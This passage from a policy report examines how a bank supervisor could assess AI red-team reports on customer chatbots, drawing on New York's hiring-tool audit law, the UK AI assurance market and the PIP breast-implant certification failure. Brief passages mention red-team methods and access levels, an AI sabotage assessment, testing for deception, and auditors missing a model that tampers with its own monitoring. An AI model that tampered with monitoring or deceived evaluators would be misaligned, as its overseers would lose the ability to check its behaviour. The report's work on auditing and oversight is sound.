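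The AI Security Institute's 2025 principles for evaluating safeguards ask a developer to state what its safeguards must achieve, describe them, gather evidence that they work, plan further checks after release, and argue that all this is enough. STREAM, a 2025 reporting standard for tests of whether a model could help someone make chemical or biological weapons, asks how each test relates to a real threat, how the testers built and scored it, how hard they tried to draw out the model's abilities, and how people performed on the same task. Both documents deal with the most capable models, but a bank could answer nearly all of these questions about its chatbot.

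| Evidence requested | Who asks for it | Can a generalist verify it? |
|---|---|---|
| A definition of each harm, with examples | Ofcom | Yes |
| Testers with varied backgrounds and expertise | Ofcom | Yes |
| A new round after every major change | Ofcom | Yes |
| Written methods and results, shared widely | Ofcom | Yes |
| Time and money set aside for repairs | Ofcom | Yes |
| A real option to cancel the launch | Ofcom | Yes, from board papers |
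| Other kinds of evaluation besides red teaming | Ofcom | Yes |
| Resources that match the risk | Ofcom | Partly |
| Success rates and a safety threshold | Ofcom | Only that they exist, and when the firm set them |
| Up-to-date techniques | Ofcom | No |
| Evidence on vulnerable customers, accountability and resilience | FCA | Mostly |
| Safeguard requirements and a plan for checks after release | AI Security Institute | Yes |
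| An argument that the evidence is enough | AI Security Institute | Only that it exists |
| How testers scored answers and drew out abilities | STREAM | Only that the report explains it |

Red teaming had no industry standard when Ofcom wrote its paper. The standards bodies ISO and IEC later began drafting a document on red teaming for their 42119 series on testing AI. The FCA could cite such a standard when telling a bank that its test fell short. The standard would probably help most with the steps an examiner can already check, because a committee can agree that testers should record which version of the system they attacked much more easily than it can agree on how good an attack must be.

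### New York's experiment with hiring tools

New York City has already asked a regulator without much AI expertise to police technical reports on AI. The City of New York's *Local Law 144 of 2021* (2021) applies to automated employment decision tools, meaning software that scores, ranks or screens people for jobs and promotions. The Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP) enforces the law, but it spends most of its time on matters such as misleading prices and subscriptions that customers can't cancel.

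DCWP's *Automated Employment Decision Tool Roundtable with Audit Industry Stakeholders* (2023), a presentation from shortly before the rules took effect in July 2023, sets out the two main duties. An employer must have had the tool audited for bias within the year before using it, and must tell candidates about the tool. The auditor must be independent, and the employer must post a summary of the results on its website. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) gives the maximum penalty as $1,500 per violation per day.

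A bias audit relies on a simple calculation. *Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación et al., 2025) gives the example of a tool that considers 100 men and 100 women and advances 50 men and 40 women. The selection rates are 0.5 and 0.4. The auditor divides each rate by the highest one, so the women's "impact ratio" is 0.4/0.5, or 0.8. The federal agencies that enforce American employment discrimination law generally treat a ratio below 0.8 as a sign of possible discrimination. Local Law 144 sets no minimum ratio, so an employer whose tool scores 0.3 has met the audit requirement once it posts the figure, although it may be breaking other discrimination laws.

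The employer also decides whether the law applies. A tool is covered only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives that output more weight than any other factor, or uses it to overrule other conclusions, including those of its own staff. Two employers could therefore use the same software, and only one would need an audit.

For *Null Compliance* (Wright et al., 2024), 155 students searched the websites of 391 employers in autumn 2023, spending up to half an hour on each, as a keen applicant might. They found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to candidates. The other employers might have broken the law, but they might also have used no such tool, decided that theirs wasn't covered, or put the report where nobody could find it. An outsider who finds no report can't tell whether the employer needed one, which makes the law harder to enforce. The paper calls this "null compliance". When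 the researchers wrote to the employers, 26 replied, and 23 of those said the law did not apply to them.

The published results were suspiciously good. Only nine of the 386 impact ratios in the reports were below 0.8, yet auditors told researchers in a companion study that many tools on the market, perhaps most, would score below that. Some auditors said clients had paid for an audit and then decided not to post it. An employer may reasonably think that a fine is less risky than giving evidence to people who might sue for discrimination. A bank that buys three red-team tests and submits only the one that found no problems is withholding unfavorable results in much the same way.

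Gerchick and colleagues later collected 116 bias audits, published in 44 reports up to November 2024. A careful generalist could have spotted several of the faults they found. They could not find the legally required date of the employer's first use of the tool in 86 per cent of the audits. Some tables gave a selection rate that didn't match the applicant numbers beside it. They found no 2024 successor to 12 of the 25 reports from 2023, though audits must be annual. An agency could have asked those employers whether they had stopped using the tools, which may explain the gap.

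Other faults took more training to spot. At least one auditor had tested a tool on scores from a random number generator, which can't show how the tool treats real people. Some employers posted audits that pooled data from several companies, so a reader couldn't tell how much of the data, if any, came from that employer. In 83 per cent of the audits, the race or sex of some applicants was missing. A generalist could notice that gap, but it would take a statistician to judge how much it mattered. Gerchick and colleagues calculated that if all the applicants with missing data belonged to a single group, 70 per cent of the impact ratios could really be below 0.8. Under the milder assumption that these applicants resembled the others, the figure was 28 per cent.

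### One violation or seventeen

In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, whose office audits public agencies, published a review of how DCWP had enforced the law in its first two years. DCWP had examined the published bias audits of 32 companies and found one problem, while the Comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential violations at the same companies.

Timko and Schmidt, in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*, say that the 17 concerned the quality of the audits, the independence of the auditors, data and methods, and public posting. They work for DCI, a consultancy that sells bias audits and produced a fifth of the reports in Gerchick and colleagues' collection, so they have an interest in how strictly the city reads such reports. The Comptroller's findings are only potential violations, and DCWP did not agree to investigate all of them. Even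 so, a generalist can check whether an auditor is independent and whether a company has posted its results, so a lack of AI expertise probably does not explain the whole gap.

DCWP had written an "Enforcement Workbook" for these reviews and could consult the city's Office of Technology and Innovation. According to DLA Piper, it did not use the workbook or consult the office when it decided whether the companies had broken the law. It took the names of the 32 companies from lists that researchers at Cornell University and the American Civil Liberties Union had published.

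DCWP relied on complaints to find other cases, and this also worked badly. When the Comptroller's staff called the city's 311 helpline to report problems with hiring tools, 75 per cent of the calls never reached DCWP. One caller was told to complain to the employer. The Comptroller said DCWP could have looked for violations without waiting for complaints, although Wright and colleagues had read the law as giving it no such power.

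DCWP replied that there was no evidence of widespread violations and that limited resources had led it to rely on complaints. It accepted ten of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations in full and one in part. It promised to consult the technology office, review bias audits more thoroughly, and use interviews and demonstrations of the tools. But it declined to study why it received so few complaints or to set up a process for finding violations on its own initiative. Its refusal to study the lack of complaints is odd, since the helpline misdirected three-quarters of its calls, which would explain much of it.

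WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026) reports that the agency has a new commissioner with a record of aggressive enforcement, a bigger budget, more staff and a Research and Analytics Division. The City of New York's *Local Law 25 of 2026* (2026) requires a study of how automated hiring tools affect employees. It is too early to say whether any of this has improved how the agency reads bias audits.

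### Why red-team reports are harder to police

A bias audit uses a fixed formula to measure how a tool treats ordinary applicants on average, so a second person with the same data should get the same ratio. A red team has no formula and must search for failures that nobody has described yet, such as a rare message that makes a chatbot fail badly. An examiner with a calculator can catch some errors in a bias audit, but a red-team report has far fewer calculations to check.

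Red teaming should also lead to repairs, and the FCA would have to decide whether they had worked. DCWP never had to do this, because Local Law 144 requires employers only to publish their ratios and gives no guidance on what to do about bad ones.

The biggest difference may be secrecy. Outsiders discovered most of what is known about New York's audits because employers had to post them on public websites. A bank has good reason to keep a red-team report confidential because publishing it could teach criminals how to attack the chatbot. The supervisor may then be the only outsider who reads the report, and if the supervisor misreads it, no student or civil liberties group will notice. Somebody would have to review a sample of the supervisor's decisions in private, as the Comptroller did for DCWP.

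New York's law therefore set DCWP an easier task than a bank supervisor faces, and DCWP still did poorly. This is discouraging, but it reflects a lack of effort more than the limits of generalists. DCWP used neither its checklist nor its specialists, so its results don't show whether they would have helped.

The bank supervisor should also learn from null compliance. If the FCA asked for red-team reports only on chatbots that "substantially" influence customers, some banks would decide that theirs don't. An examiner should first ask for a list of every AI system that deals with customers, including those the bank considers exempt, and then ask which ones nobody has red-teamed.

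### Do checklists only produce paperwork?

Feffer and colleagues asked in 2024 what role, if any, red teaming could play in regulation. A checklist could easily make that role a bad one. Once banks know what examiners look for, they will write reports that contain it. Testers will spend hours filling in forms instead of attacking the chatbot. An examiner who ticks every box may feel less need to call a specialist, and the bank's board may take the ticks as proof that the chatbot is safe.

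A worthless audit can do harm if people believe it, and New York provides some evidence for this worry. Employers had a strong reason to aim for impact ratios above 0.8, even though that number wasn't in the law. One auditor said tools had "passed" its standards when most of the applicants' demographic data was missing, and Gerchick and colleagues found no published audit in which it had failed a tool. Early news coverage said the law would make companies prove their hiring software was free of bias, but it never required that.

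But the same evidence shows that the failures can be basic. Audits lacked dates that the law required, contained sums that didn't add up, or expired with no visible replacement. Catching these errors matters, and it doesn't require understanding machine learning. If the bank's testers attacked the chatbot before it could see account records, their skill can't make up for having tested the wrong version. A specialist might study the attacks for a week before asking which version was tested, but an examiner could find out in an afternoon.

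The paperwork problem also depends on what the examiner asks for. A bank can easily tick a box that says "the tested version matches the live version", but it would have to falsify the log of changes, which its engineers wrote for their own use. Time sheets, invoices and raw transcripts are also harder to fake than a ticked box. The examiner can also choose a few attempts at random and ask the testers to explain them, or watch a demonstration. These requests create little new paperwork if the bank has kept proper records, and the examiner will find out if it hasn't.

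A checklist does the most harm when a report that meets every item counts as approved. The examiner should use the checklist to send bad reports back, and treat the rest as ready for a specialist to review. If the FCA has too few specialists to read all of these, it can assign them the reports on chatbots that handle money or advise people in debt, and a random sample of the others so that banks can't predict which reports will get a closer look.

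## Private AI testing firms

The FCA has too few specialists to repeat the red teaming that banks pay for, so it depends heavily on the firms the banks hire. Britain seems to have plenty of these firms. The *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025), from the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, counts 524 companies in AI assurance and values the 2024 market at about £1.01 billion. The companies employ more than 12,000 people, according to *One year on* (2026), from the technology trade association techUK.

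These figures cover much more than red teaming. They include companies that review a bank's AI policies, for example, and DSIT says that independent third-party firms make up a fairly small part of the market. Probably far fewer than 524 firms could competently attack a bank's chatbot. Forecasts of the market's growth are also shaky. DSIT thinks the market could grow more than eighteen-fold, to £18.8 billion by 2035, if barriers to AI adoption come down. BCS, the professional body for IT, repeated that forecast in a June 2026 announcement, but also quoted a techUK director predicting six-fold growth over the next decade.

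A bank looking for a red team could approach several kinds of organisation:

- Specialist AI testing companies attack models and the products built on them. Gray Swan and Haize Labs, for example, test whether a model's safeguards hold up. Advai, which supports the FCA's AI Live Testing, also sells red teaming.
- Security consultancies break into computer systems for a living. Their trade is much older, but many of their staff have little experience of attacking language models.
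- Accounting and law firms mostly review how a company governs its AI. They often know the bank already, and may hire a specialist for the technical work.
- Non-profit evaluators such as METR and Apollo Research mainly test the most capable models for developers, looking for dangerous abilities or a tendency to deceive.

Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) estimate in *Frontier AI Auditing* that non-profits and government institutes have only a few hundred full-time staff in total who assess the safety of the most advanced AI. They put METR at 21 to 50 people and Apollo at 15 to 20. A bank doesn't need a tester who can judge whether a model could help build a biological weapon, so it can choose from a larger pool. But it will compete with AI developers for anyone who is very good at attacking language models.

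Developers and deployers hire most of these testers, though others increasingly want to see the results. techUK mentions investors, insurers and large organisations' software buyers. This demand should bring more money into testing, but it may not improve the tests much, since an insurer that only asks for a certificate has the same difficulty telling a good test from a bad one as the bank supervisor does.

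### The government's plan for better testers

DSIT's roadmap identifies four weaknesses in the market: uncertain quality, a shortage of skilled people, poor access to information about the systems under test, and the difficulty of keeping up with AI. The law firm Burges Salmon explains that it is unclear what standards assurance should meet while the technology is still developing. Some companies already offer AI assurance certificates, but the UK Accreditation Service (UKAS), the national body that checks certifiers, has not accredited them.

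The government considered three ways to improve quality: certification of individual professionals, much as accountants qualify; certification of the process a testing firm follows; and accreditation by UKAS of the firm itself as competent. It chose to begin with professional certification and leave the other two for later. ICAEW, the chartered accountants' institute, notes that the technical standards are still few and narrow. That makes the order sensible, because an assessor needs a standard to judge a firm or process against, whereas an examiner can already test whether a person understands language models and knows how to run an assessment.

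A certified tester solves only part of a bank supervisor's problem. The certificate would show that the tester had the right knowledge at the time of the exam, but not that two weeks was long enough for the test or that the bank had let the tester attack the connection to account records. The first certificates will also probably be in AI auditing, according to techUK, and someone who is good at auditing AI governance may not be good at attacking AI systems.

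Progress since the roadmap has been slow. In January 2026 the government put £10.5 million into a Centre for AI Measurement at the National Physical Laboratory (Horton, 2026, *NPL to lead new Centre for AI Measurement*). The centre is a core part of an AI Assurance Innovation Fund, which an OECD database entry puts at £11 million (*UK AI Assurance Innovation Fund*, 2026). The centre should help make attack success rates comparable if it can persuade testers to measure the same things in the same way.

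The AI Assurance Stakeholder Consortium, which will develop the new profession, did not start work until June, nine months after the roadmap. BCS leads it, and its members include UKAS, the British Standards Institute and the Ada Lovelace Institute, a research body that studies the social effects of AI. It has one year to produce a voluntary code of ethics, a skills framework, and a map of the information that testers need from the companies they assess. The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Going pro?* (2025) lists what a profession usually has, including training or certification, a code of conduct and membership bodies. In September 2026 techUK reported that AI assurance still had no agreed competency framework or professional body.

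UKAS has been working on accreditation for bodies that certify organisations against ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for managing AI. UKAS presents this as support for the government's plan. Certification may well lead banks to keep better records of their AI systems, but a bank could earn the certificate without anyone red teaming its chatbot.

### From choosing a tester to publishing the result

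The best public evidence on how outside testing works comes from AI developers, because banks keep their contracts private. Brundage and colleagues reviewed how developers used outside testing as of December 2025. Most of the weaknesses they found could also occur when a bank hires outside testers.

The bank chooses its own tester, so it might ask three firms for proposals and hire the one that never seems to delay a launch. The evaluators' own draft standard prohibits payment that depends on the result, but the tester still hopes to be hired again. Financial auditors limit this pressure by treating a client as a threat to their independence once it supplies about 10 or 15 per cent of their fees. A testing firm would need at least ten equal-sized clients to stay at or below 10 per cent. That is hard for a specialist serving a handful of AI developers but should be easier for one that serves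 banks, so a supervisor could reasonably ask what share of the tester's fees the bank supplies.

The contract sets the scope of the testing and who may see the results. Developers and evaluators usually negotiate each contract separately and keep it confidential. If the scope is narrow, a company can keep a promise to test while leaving out the risk that matters. If the bank's contract lists six harms and the testers find a seventh, they may have no right to pursue it. Brundage and colleagues want testers to choose their own methods and to be able to widen the scope as they learn more. A bank will worry about an open-ended bill, but it could set aside a few days for whatever the testers find most worrying.

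The contract also determines access. Casper, Kolt and colleagues (2024), in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, argued that black-box access, which means sending a model questions and reading its answers, is not enough. With white-box access, a tester can also see the model's weights (the numbers it learned in training) and watch its internal activity. Attack software can then calculate which changes to a message will push the model towards a harmful answer, whereas a black-box tester has to guess. The tester can also train the model a little further to see whether it has harmful abilities that it doesn't normally show. The paper uses "outside-the-box access" to mean access to documents, training data, code and the results of the developer's own tests, which help a tester decide where to look.

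Suppose the bank's chatbot refuses to reveal a balance. A black-box tester can't tell whether the model refused or a filter caught its answer. If only the filter stopped the disclosure, the bank has one defence instead of the two it thought it had, and a change to the filter could expose every account.

*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) treats black-box tests as the minimum for any informative audit because they show how the particular system behaves, while documents about it may not. Casper and colleagues also think queries are useful, so the two papers disagree less than their titles suggest. Black-box tests of the live chatbot are probably the best available evidence on whether it misquotes fees. To find a rare message that unlocks an account, testers need more access, and the bank can supply some of it. The bank owns the filters, the standing instructions and the logs,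 and can let testers switch each filter off in a copy of the system, but it usually can't give them the model's weights.

Access had improved only a little by the end of 2025. Most outside evaluators of advanced models still had only black-box access, often the same as any paying customer. The deepest access that Brundage and colleagues knew of included the model's chain of thought, versions with fewer safeguards, some private documents and one staff interview. Developers also limited how many questions evaluators could send, switched to weaker versions of the model when their computers were busy, and updated models in the middle of an evaluation. If the developer updated the model on the sixth day of the bank's ten-day test, half the attempts would have been made on a version of the chatbot that was no longer in use.

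Evaluators of new models rarely get more than a few weeks, and often get only days, because developers give them access shortly before launch. The bank's two weeks are within this normal range, which is too short to answer many of the questions people have.

The testers then show the client a draft. The client needs this chance to correct mistakes, such as a misunderstanding of how the bank handles a complaint. But it can also ask for gentler language. Persuading the testers to call a serious weakness "moderate" may be enough to turn a bad report into a clean one. Brundage and colleagues suggest recording the client's objections and the testers' answers in the final report. The bank's supervisor should ask for the draft as well.

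The client may also fix weaknesses before the report is final. That is a good use of the test, but if the final report leaves out the fixed weaknesses, the supervisor loses evidence that the testing team can find at least some serious flaws.

Results can lose their meaning at the last step, when they are published. Developers publish "system cards" about new models, which sometimes mention outside testers without naming them or explaining what they did. By contrast, when Anthropic published an assessment of whether its models might sabotage people's work, METR reviewed an unredacted version and could say publicly whether the redactions were reasonable. A bank has good reasons to publish nothing, but it will often prepare a shorter version for its board or its supervisor. The testers could sign a statement that this version is fair and leaves out nothing serious.

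### When the bank cannot see inside the model

A tester with access to everything a bank owns still lacks access to the supplier's underlying model. Firms responding to the FCA's proposal for AI Live Testing raised this repeatedly, saying that suppliers may be unable or unwilling to explain their algorithms, known biases in the training data, or margins of error. Some suppliers also update large models continuously without the user seeing the change. Respondents worried that the FCA might blame a firm for not testing a bought-in model enough, and a few wanted the scheme to explore what a firm must do when its supplier refuses to answer.

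Some respondents said in 2025 that firms therefore tended to use only models they had built themselves. This probably describes credit scoring better than chatbots, since few banks could train a competitive language model. Firms that buy AI made the same complaint about suppliers in the FCA's *Cyber Coordination Group insights 2025* (April 2026), which summarised a year of discussions in a programme of up to 140 financial firms. Members still found it hard to learn how their suppliers used AI, partly because some suppliers engaged only intermittently. Without stronger contracts, they risked "inheriting unknown vulnerabilities".

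The FCA doesn't say how many of the 140 firms had this problem, and the discussions covered suppliers' AI in general, including AI built into other products. The findings also set no new expectations, so they give a bank no guidance on what to do about a supplier that won't answer.

A bank can insist on a fixed version of the model, if the supplier offers one, and on notice before the supplier withdraws it. It can also save the attacks that worked in earlier tests and rerun them every night, which would catch some changes the supplier didn't announce. Brundage and colleagues mention an early tool that looks for changes in a model's "fingerprint", the statistical pattern of its answers. From these measures, the bank can learn that its red-team report is out of date, but not what is inside the model.

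The bank could also run an open-weight model, one whose weights anyone can download, on its own computers. Its testers could have white-box access, and the model would change only when the bank changed it. The bank still wouldn't have seen the training data, and it would take over security work that a large developer may do better. This might be worth the trouble for a chatbot that moves money, but hardly for one that only answers questions about opening hours.

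Large banks can bargain for better terms, but a small building society has little influence over a company like OpenAI. Financial firms would do better to agree on a standard set of questions and send it together. A tester should also record every request the developer refuses. In financial auditing, an auditor who can't get important evidence may have to qualify the opinion or decline to give one, and Brundage and colleagues want AI auditors to draw similar conclusions when a company withholds access without a good reason. If the developer won't say whether the model changed during the test, the bank's report shouldn't imply that it stayed the same.

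### Four levels of assurance

Most banks will never test the inside of a developer's model, so they would benefit if someone else did and explained how far to trust the result. Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) for audits of the companies that build the most advanced AI. Each level indicates how deeply the auditors looked and what they could still have missed. The paper's cost figures are rough estimates.

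| Level | Time | What the auditors can see | What they could still miss | Estimated cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months | Answers from several versions of one system, and a few private documents | Any deliberate concealment, and gaps between policy and practice | $300,000 to $600,000 |
| AAL-2, moderate | Months | Parts of the system's workings, internal safety documents, records of decisions, and staff in several departments | Sophisticated fraud, and problems in areas they did not sample | $1 million or more |
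| AAL-3, high | Several years | All models and training data, with continuous monitoring | Very sophisticated deception, such as tampering with the monitoring itself | Several million dollars a year |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | Everything above, plus checks on the computer hardware and surprise inspections | Ways of cheating that nobody has thought of | Several million dollars a year |

They recommend the lowest level for every developer of advanced AI and the second-lowest for the leading developers. Only the lowest was in use when they wrote, and they thought the top two might become feasible during 2027 if investment started soon.

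The levels would help a bank supervisor interpret a developer's claim that outsiders have "audited" its model. At present that claim could mean almost anything, but a supervisor who saw the label AAL-1 would know that the auditors had accepted most of the company's statements without checking them. The label would still describe the depth of the work better than its quality, because a careless team could spend three months with full access and miss an obvious flaw. Even a good audit of the developer would not replace the bank's own red team.

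The largest developers can easily afford a million dollars, so cost is a weaker objection in their case. Smaller ones may not be able to, and Brundage and colleagues accept that some startups might abandon products. Banks could then have fewer suppliers and even less bargaining power.

The shortage of people is more serious. Suppose the world has 300 suitable specialists and an AAL-2 audit takes ten of them three months. They could complete 120 audits a year if they did nothing else. That might cover the main developers, but audits at the higher levels take years. Brundage and colleagues think the field could soon meet demand for lower-level audits by training academics and graduate students, but not demand for the highest level. If governments made audits compulsory before there were enough good auditors, weak firms would do the rest.

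Auditors could also come to favour the clients who pay them. Professional standards don't reliably prevent this, since auditors approved the accounts of Enron and Wirecard before both companies collapsed in scandal. The proposal requires someone else to pay the auditor only at AAL-3 and above, so audited companies would still pay at the levels that are likely to exist soon. Insurers, regulators or an industry levy could fund the audits instead, and an experiment in another industry suggests that who pays matters. Several of the paper's authors work for organisations that would carry out the audits, including METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, so they know the work unusually well but also have an interest in there being more of it.

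To keep auditors honest, the paper proposes accrediting people and firms and creating a body to audit them. Its model is the American board that inspects the auditors of listed companies, sets standards, and can punish firms that break them. Sector regulators would then not have to judge testers alone. But the body would need new laws in most countries and would have to hire from the same small pool of experts. It could also enforce outdated testing methods.

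### Licensed verifiers and protection from lawsuits

Another proposal would give private testers more authority. The government would decide how much risk is acceptable and license private firms, often called independent verification organisations, to work out how a developer can stay below that limit and check that it does. In some versions, a developer that passes gets partial protection from lawsuits. Supporters hope the verifiers would compete to find better and cheaper tests and could change their methods faster than a regulator can change its rules.

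Verifiers could also compete by being lenient. A developer choosing between two licensed firms has a reason to prefer the one that will pass it, and the government would need technical staff to detect the leniency. The government would also struggle to state the acceptable risk precisely enough for anyone to check when the harms are as varied as those from bad debt advice. The proposal suits a government with a strong technical agency much better than a sector regulator with a few specialists.

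The protection from lawsuits is the most questionable part. Brundage and colleagues warn against giving companies "something for nothing", such as broad immunity in return for a shallow audit. They think the case for immunity is strongest when a user knowingly misuses a model in a way that even the best precautions couldn't have prevented. It is much weaker when a customer loses a home after bad advice from a chatbot. If the developer were immune, the customer could probably claim only from the bank, which might be unable to recover the money from the developer.

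Testers may need legal protection. AI companies' terms of use often forbid attempts to get round safeguards, so a researcher who does this in good faith may lose an account or receive a legal threat. A bank's red team could have the bank's permission and still break the developer's rules. A safe harbour would protect people who test in good faith, provided they report weaknesses responsibly and don't steal or misuse data. Developers can act before any legislation by promising in their terms not to punish such testers. The main risk is that a criminal caught attacking a chatbot will claim to be a researcher, so testers should have to register or announce their work beforehand where they can.

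Paid auditors also fear that a client might sue them over an honest report that hurts its sales or share price. Small testing firms could then refuse to test the riskiest systems, which most need testing. But liability also gives testers a reason to do the work properly, as in Dulleck and Kerschbamer's model. The law could protect testers who report a weakness in good faith, while allowing claims against those who carelessly give a clean result.

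A few firms asked the FCA for a safe harbour for companies that disclose failures found during AI Live Testing. This could encourage a bank to admit that its red team had made its chatbot fail. The FCA could safely offer this protection for weaknesses that the bank found and repaired before any customer was harmed. Under a broader safe harbour, a bank could launch a chatbot it knew to be faulty, report the fault, and expect leniency when customers lost money.

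## When private certifiers failed: breast implants, the Boeing 737 MAX and Grenfell cladding

Public authorities relied on hired or delegated testers long before AI red teaming existed. Most of that work attracts no attention, but three failures led to long investigations: French breast implants filled with unapproved silicone, the Boeing 737 MAX airliner, and the cladding on Grenfell Tower in London. The investigators recorded who did the testing and who paid for it, so readers can work out what each authority could have noticed without expertise in silicone, flight control or fire.

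### PIP and the inspectors it was expecting

Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP), a French company, needed a certificate from a notified body to sell breast implants in the EU. It chose TÜV Rheinland, a German testing group, and paid for the work. A deputy in the French National Assembly objected in a parliamentary question that manufacturers pay their certifiers and know in advance when the certifiers will visit.

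TÜV approved PIP's quality system in October 1997. In 2004, after the EU moved breast implants into its highest risk class, TÜV also examined the design file for PIP's silicone implants. Neither step included a laboratory test of an implant. The auditors assessed whether PIP had sound procedures for ordering, checking and storing its materials. The design file named a medical gel from a supplier called Nusil, but PIP had been filling many of its implants with industrial silicone since October 2002.

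According to Le Quotidien du Médecin's *Prothèses PIP*, TÜV inspected PIP's premises 13 times between October 1997 and January 2010 and never found a breach. The law let notified bodies arrive unannounced, but the European Commission's *Implementation of the Joint Plan for Immediate Actions* (2014) says they had never used that power. This mattered because PIP's staff hid the unapproved gel only when they knew auditors were coming, according to appeal court findings that the Cour de cassation, France's highest civil court, accepted in *Pourvoi n° 21-14.843* (2023).

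PIP could prepare for every visit in the same way, so the later clean results added almost no evidence to the first. Had the visits been independent, each with a one-in-five chance of exposing the fraud, ten visits would have missed it only about 11 per cent of the time.

The French health products agency, then called AFSSAPS and now ANSM, saw little of TÜV's work. ANSM's *Situation update of the controls regarding the Poly Implant Prothèse company*, a review the health authorities wrote after the scandal, says TÜV did not send its annual reports to the agency. The agency itself inspected PIP in June 2001 and found a significant number of discrepancies. It accepted the company's explanations and some satisfactory sample tests, and did not inspect again until March 2010.

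In the meantime the agency relied on reports of ruptures and other incidents. Health professionals sent it 8 reports about PIP's silicone implants in 2007, 34 in 2008 and 41 in 2009. It analysed the 2008 figures only in mid-2009, once it had sales numbers to compare them with. The rupture rate looked similar to other makers' until 2009, so the numbers alone were a weak warning. But one surgeon also wrote repeatedly and got no reply, and the agency would not have needed expertise in silicone to answer those letters.

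PIP's purchase records were a much better clue. The company deleted its purchases of unapproved gel from its database but left the Nusil purchases in place. The records showed that it bought no Nusil gel in 2004, though it made about 20,000 implants that year that were supposed to contain it. Anyone who compared the two figures would have had good reason to make an unannounced inspection. Asking Nusil how much gel it had delivered would also have exposed the problem.

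TÜV disputes that the fraud was easy to find, calling it "undetectable" in AFP's *German certifier in breast implant scandal set for retrial* (2018). In *Decisions of the French Supreme Court in the PIP breast implant case* (2023), TÜV Rheinland points out that the criminal courts treated it as a victim, and says its job was to verify PIP's procedures, not to test finished products. It also argued in court that matching gel to implants was complicated, because an auditor had to pick out one material among many and allow for old stock. That may be true in an ordinary year, but it doesn't adequately explain missing a year with no purchases.

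The health authorities' review also doubted that even a surprise inspection would have uncovered such an elaborate fraud. But the authorities had left PIP uninspected for almost nine years, so they had an interest in reaching that conclusion. The courts' view is more convincing because they later had the evidence from the criminal investigation.

Up to 400,000 women worldwide received PIP's silicone implants. The gel was irritating, and some implants ruptured early. An EU scientific committee concluded in 2014 that there was no convincing medical reason to remove intact implants, although France had already recommended offering removal. PIP's founder received a four-year prison sentence for fraud.

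### When a certifier has to look harder

PIP went bankrupt, so patients sued TÜV. One of them, Elisabeth Schmitt, had received her implants in Germany in 2008 and asked for €40,000. She argued that TÜV would have discovered the fraud if it had read PIP's delivery notes and invoices.

The German courts asked the Court of Justice of the European Union what the law required. Its *Judgment in Case C-219/15* (2017) held that a notified body had no general duty to make surprise inspections, test devices or read a manufacturer's business records. But a body with evidence that a device might not comply had to take all the steps needed to do its job. The court left the question of whether patients could claim damages to national law.

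The French courts took years to apply this. A commercial court in Toulon held TÜV liable in 2013, an appeal court cleared it in 2015, and the Cour de cassation overturned the appeal ruling in 2018. Jones Day's *French Supreme Court Clarifies Surveillance Obligations of Notified Bodies* (2019) explains that the court thought TÜV should have investigated the mismatch between gel and implants because TÜV had said it checked PIP's raw-material records.

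The litigation then split into several cases. In one, the Aix-en-Provence court of appeal found TÜV liable, accepting the claims of 13,456 women and rejecting those of 6,205 who could not prove that they had the certified model (Cour d'appel d'Aix-en-Provence, *Confirmation des jugements du tribunal de commerce de Toulon*, 2021). In 2023 the Cour de cassation agreed that TÜV was at fault but sent the issue of damages back to another court. The appeal judges had held TÜV responsible for implants sold since April 2001, although the fraud started in late 2002 and they thought TÜV should have noticed it at an audit in November 2004. According to Bandon-Tourret and Clarac (2025), in *Product Liability and Safety 2025*, two more rulings in 2024 confirmed that a certifier can be liable for failing to make an unannounced inspection when the facts call for one.

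These rulings could discourage certifiers from asking for the invoices, since a certifier has no general duty to read them but becomes liable for missing something in those it did read. Similarly, a bank's red team might avoid taking the bank's full change log because it could be blamed for overlooking something in it. The supervisor or the contract should therefore require testers to examine the log.

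### Surprise visits and a shortage of certifiers

After the scandal, the EU told notified bodies to use the powers they already had. The *Commission Recommendation of 24 September 2013* (European Commission, 2013) asked them to audit manufacturers unannounced at least once every three years, with two or more auditors spending at least a day. The auditors should take a recent device, preferably from the production line, and check it against its technical file. Where a manufacturer might swap one raw material for another, they should also compare the amount of material bought with the number of products made, a check that would have caught PIP.

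The Commission and member states also began to inspect the notified bodies together, which made it harder for a national authority to be lenient with a local firm. By May 2014 they had assessed at least one notified body in 22 of the 23 countries that had any. Every assessment found between 5 and 20 failures to meet requirements, and about half the countries had a body with at least one major failure. The bodies often lacked evidence that their staff were qualified. One body lost its status completely, and several others stopped work during 2013.

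Of the 22 bodies assessed in the first year, only five had carried out an unannounced audit. Another 14 had reserved the right to do so in their contracts or certificates but had never used it. A bank supervisor who finds a clause allowing surprise tests in a red-team contract should therefore ask when anyone last used it.

The EU turned these practices into binding law with its Medical Device Regulation, which took effect in 2021 and requires an unannounced audit at least once every five years. The EU has since extended the transition periods several times because the certifiers, known as notified bodies, lacked capacity, according to A&O Shearman's *Medical devices*. Amand-Eeckhout (2026) reports in *Medical devices* that an official evaluation concluded the rules had caused unnecessary costs, bottlenecks, and delays before patients could get new devices. Those delays may harm patients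 too, though those patients are harder to identify than the women who received PIP's implants.

In December 2025 the Commission proposed to relax the rules. Morgan Lewis' *European Commission Issues Proposal to Simplify Medical Devices Regulations* (2025) describes fewer routine surveillance audits, more remote audits, and surprise audits only when something has raised suspicion. But joint teams would monitor the notified bodies themselves every year instead of every five years, according to the law firm Osborne Clarke.

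Requiring a cause for surprise audits looks like a mistake for high-risk devices. PIP's purchase records gave good cause for a surprise visit, but nobody acted because nobody compared the figures. A for-cause rule works only if someone routinely looks for causes, and certifiers may still lack the data to do this. In 2014 the Commission said data protection rules had kept certifiers out of Eudamed, the EU's medical device database, and RAPS's *Euro Roundup* reports that a trade group was still asking for access while the new reform was pending.

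The European Parliament's health committee has since adopted its position on the reform, according to Pharmazeutische Zeitung's *EU plant einfachere Zulassung von Medizinprodukten*. The TÜV-Verband, which represents German testing companies, warned that the committee's version would mean fewer independent checks. Its members sell those checks, but the PIP case supports their concern.

### Boeing's employees and the FAA

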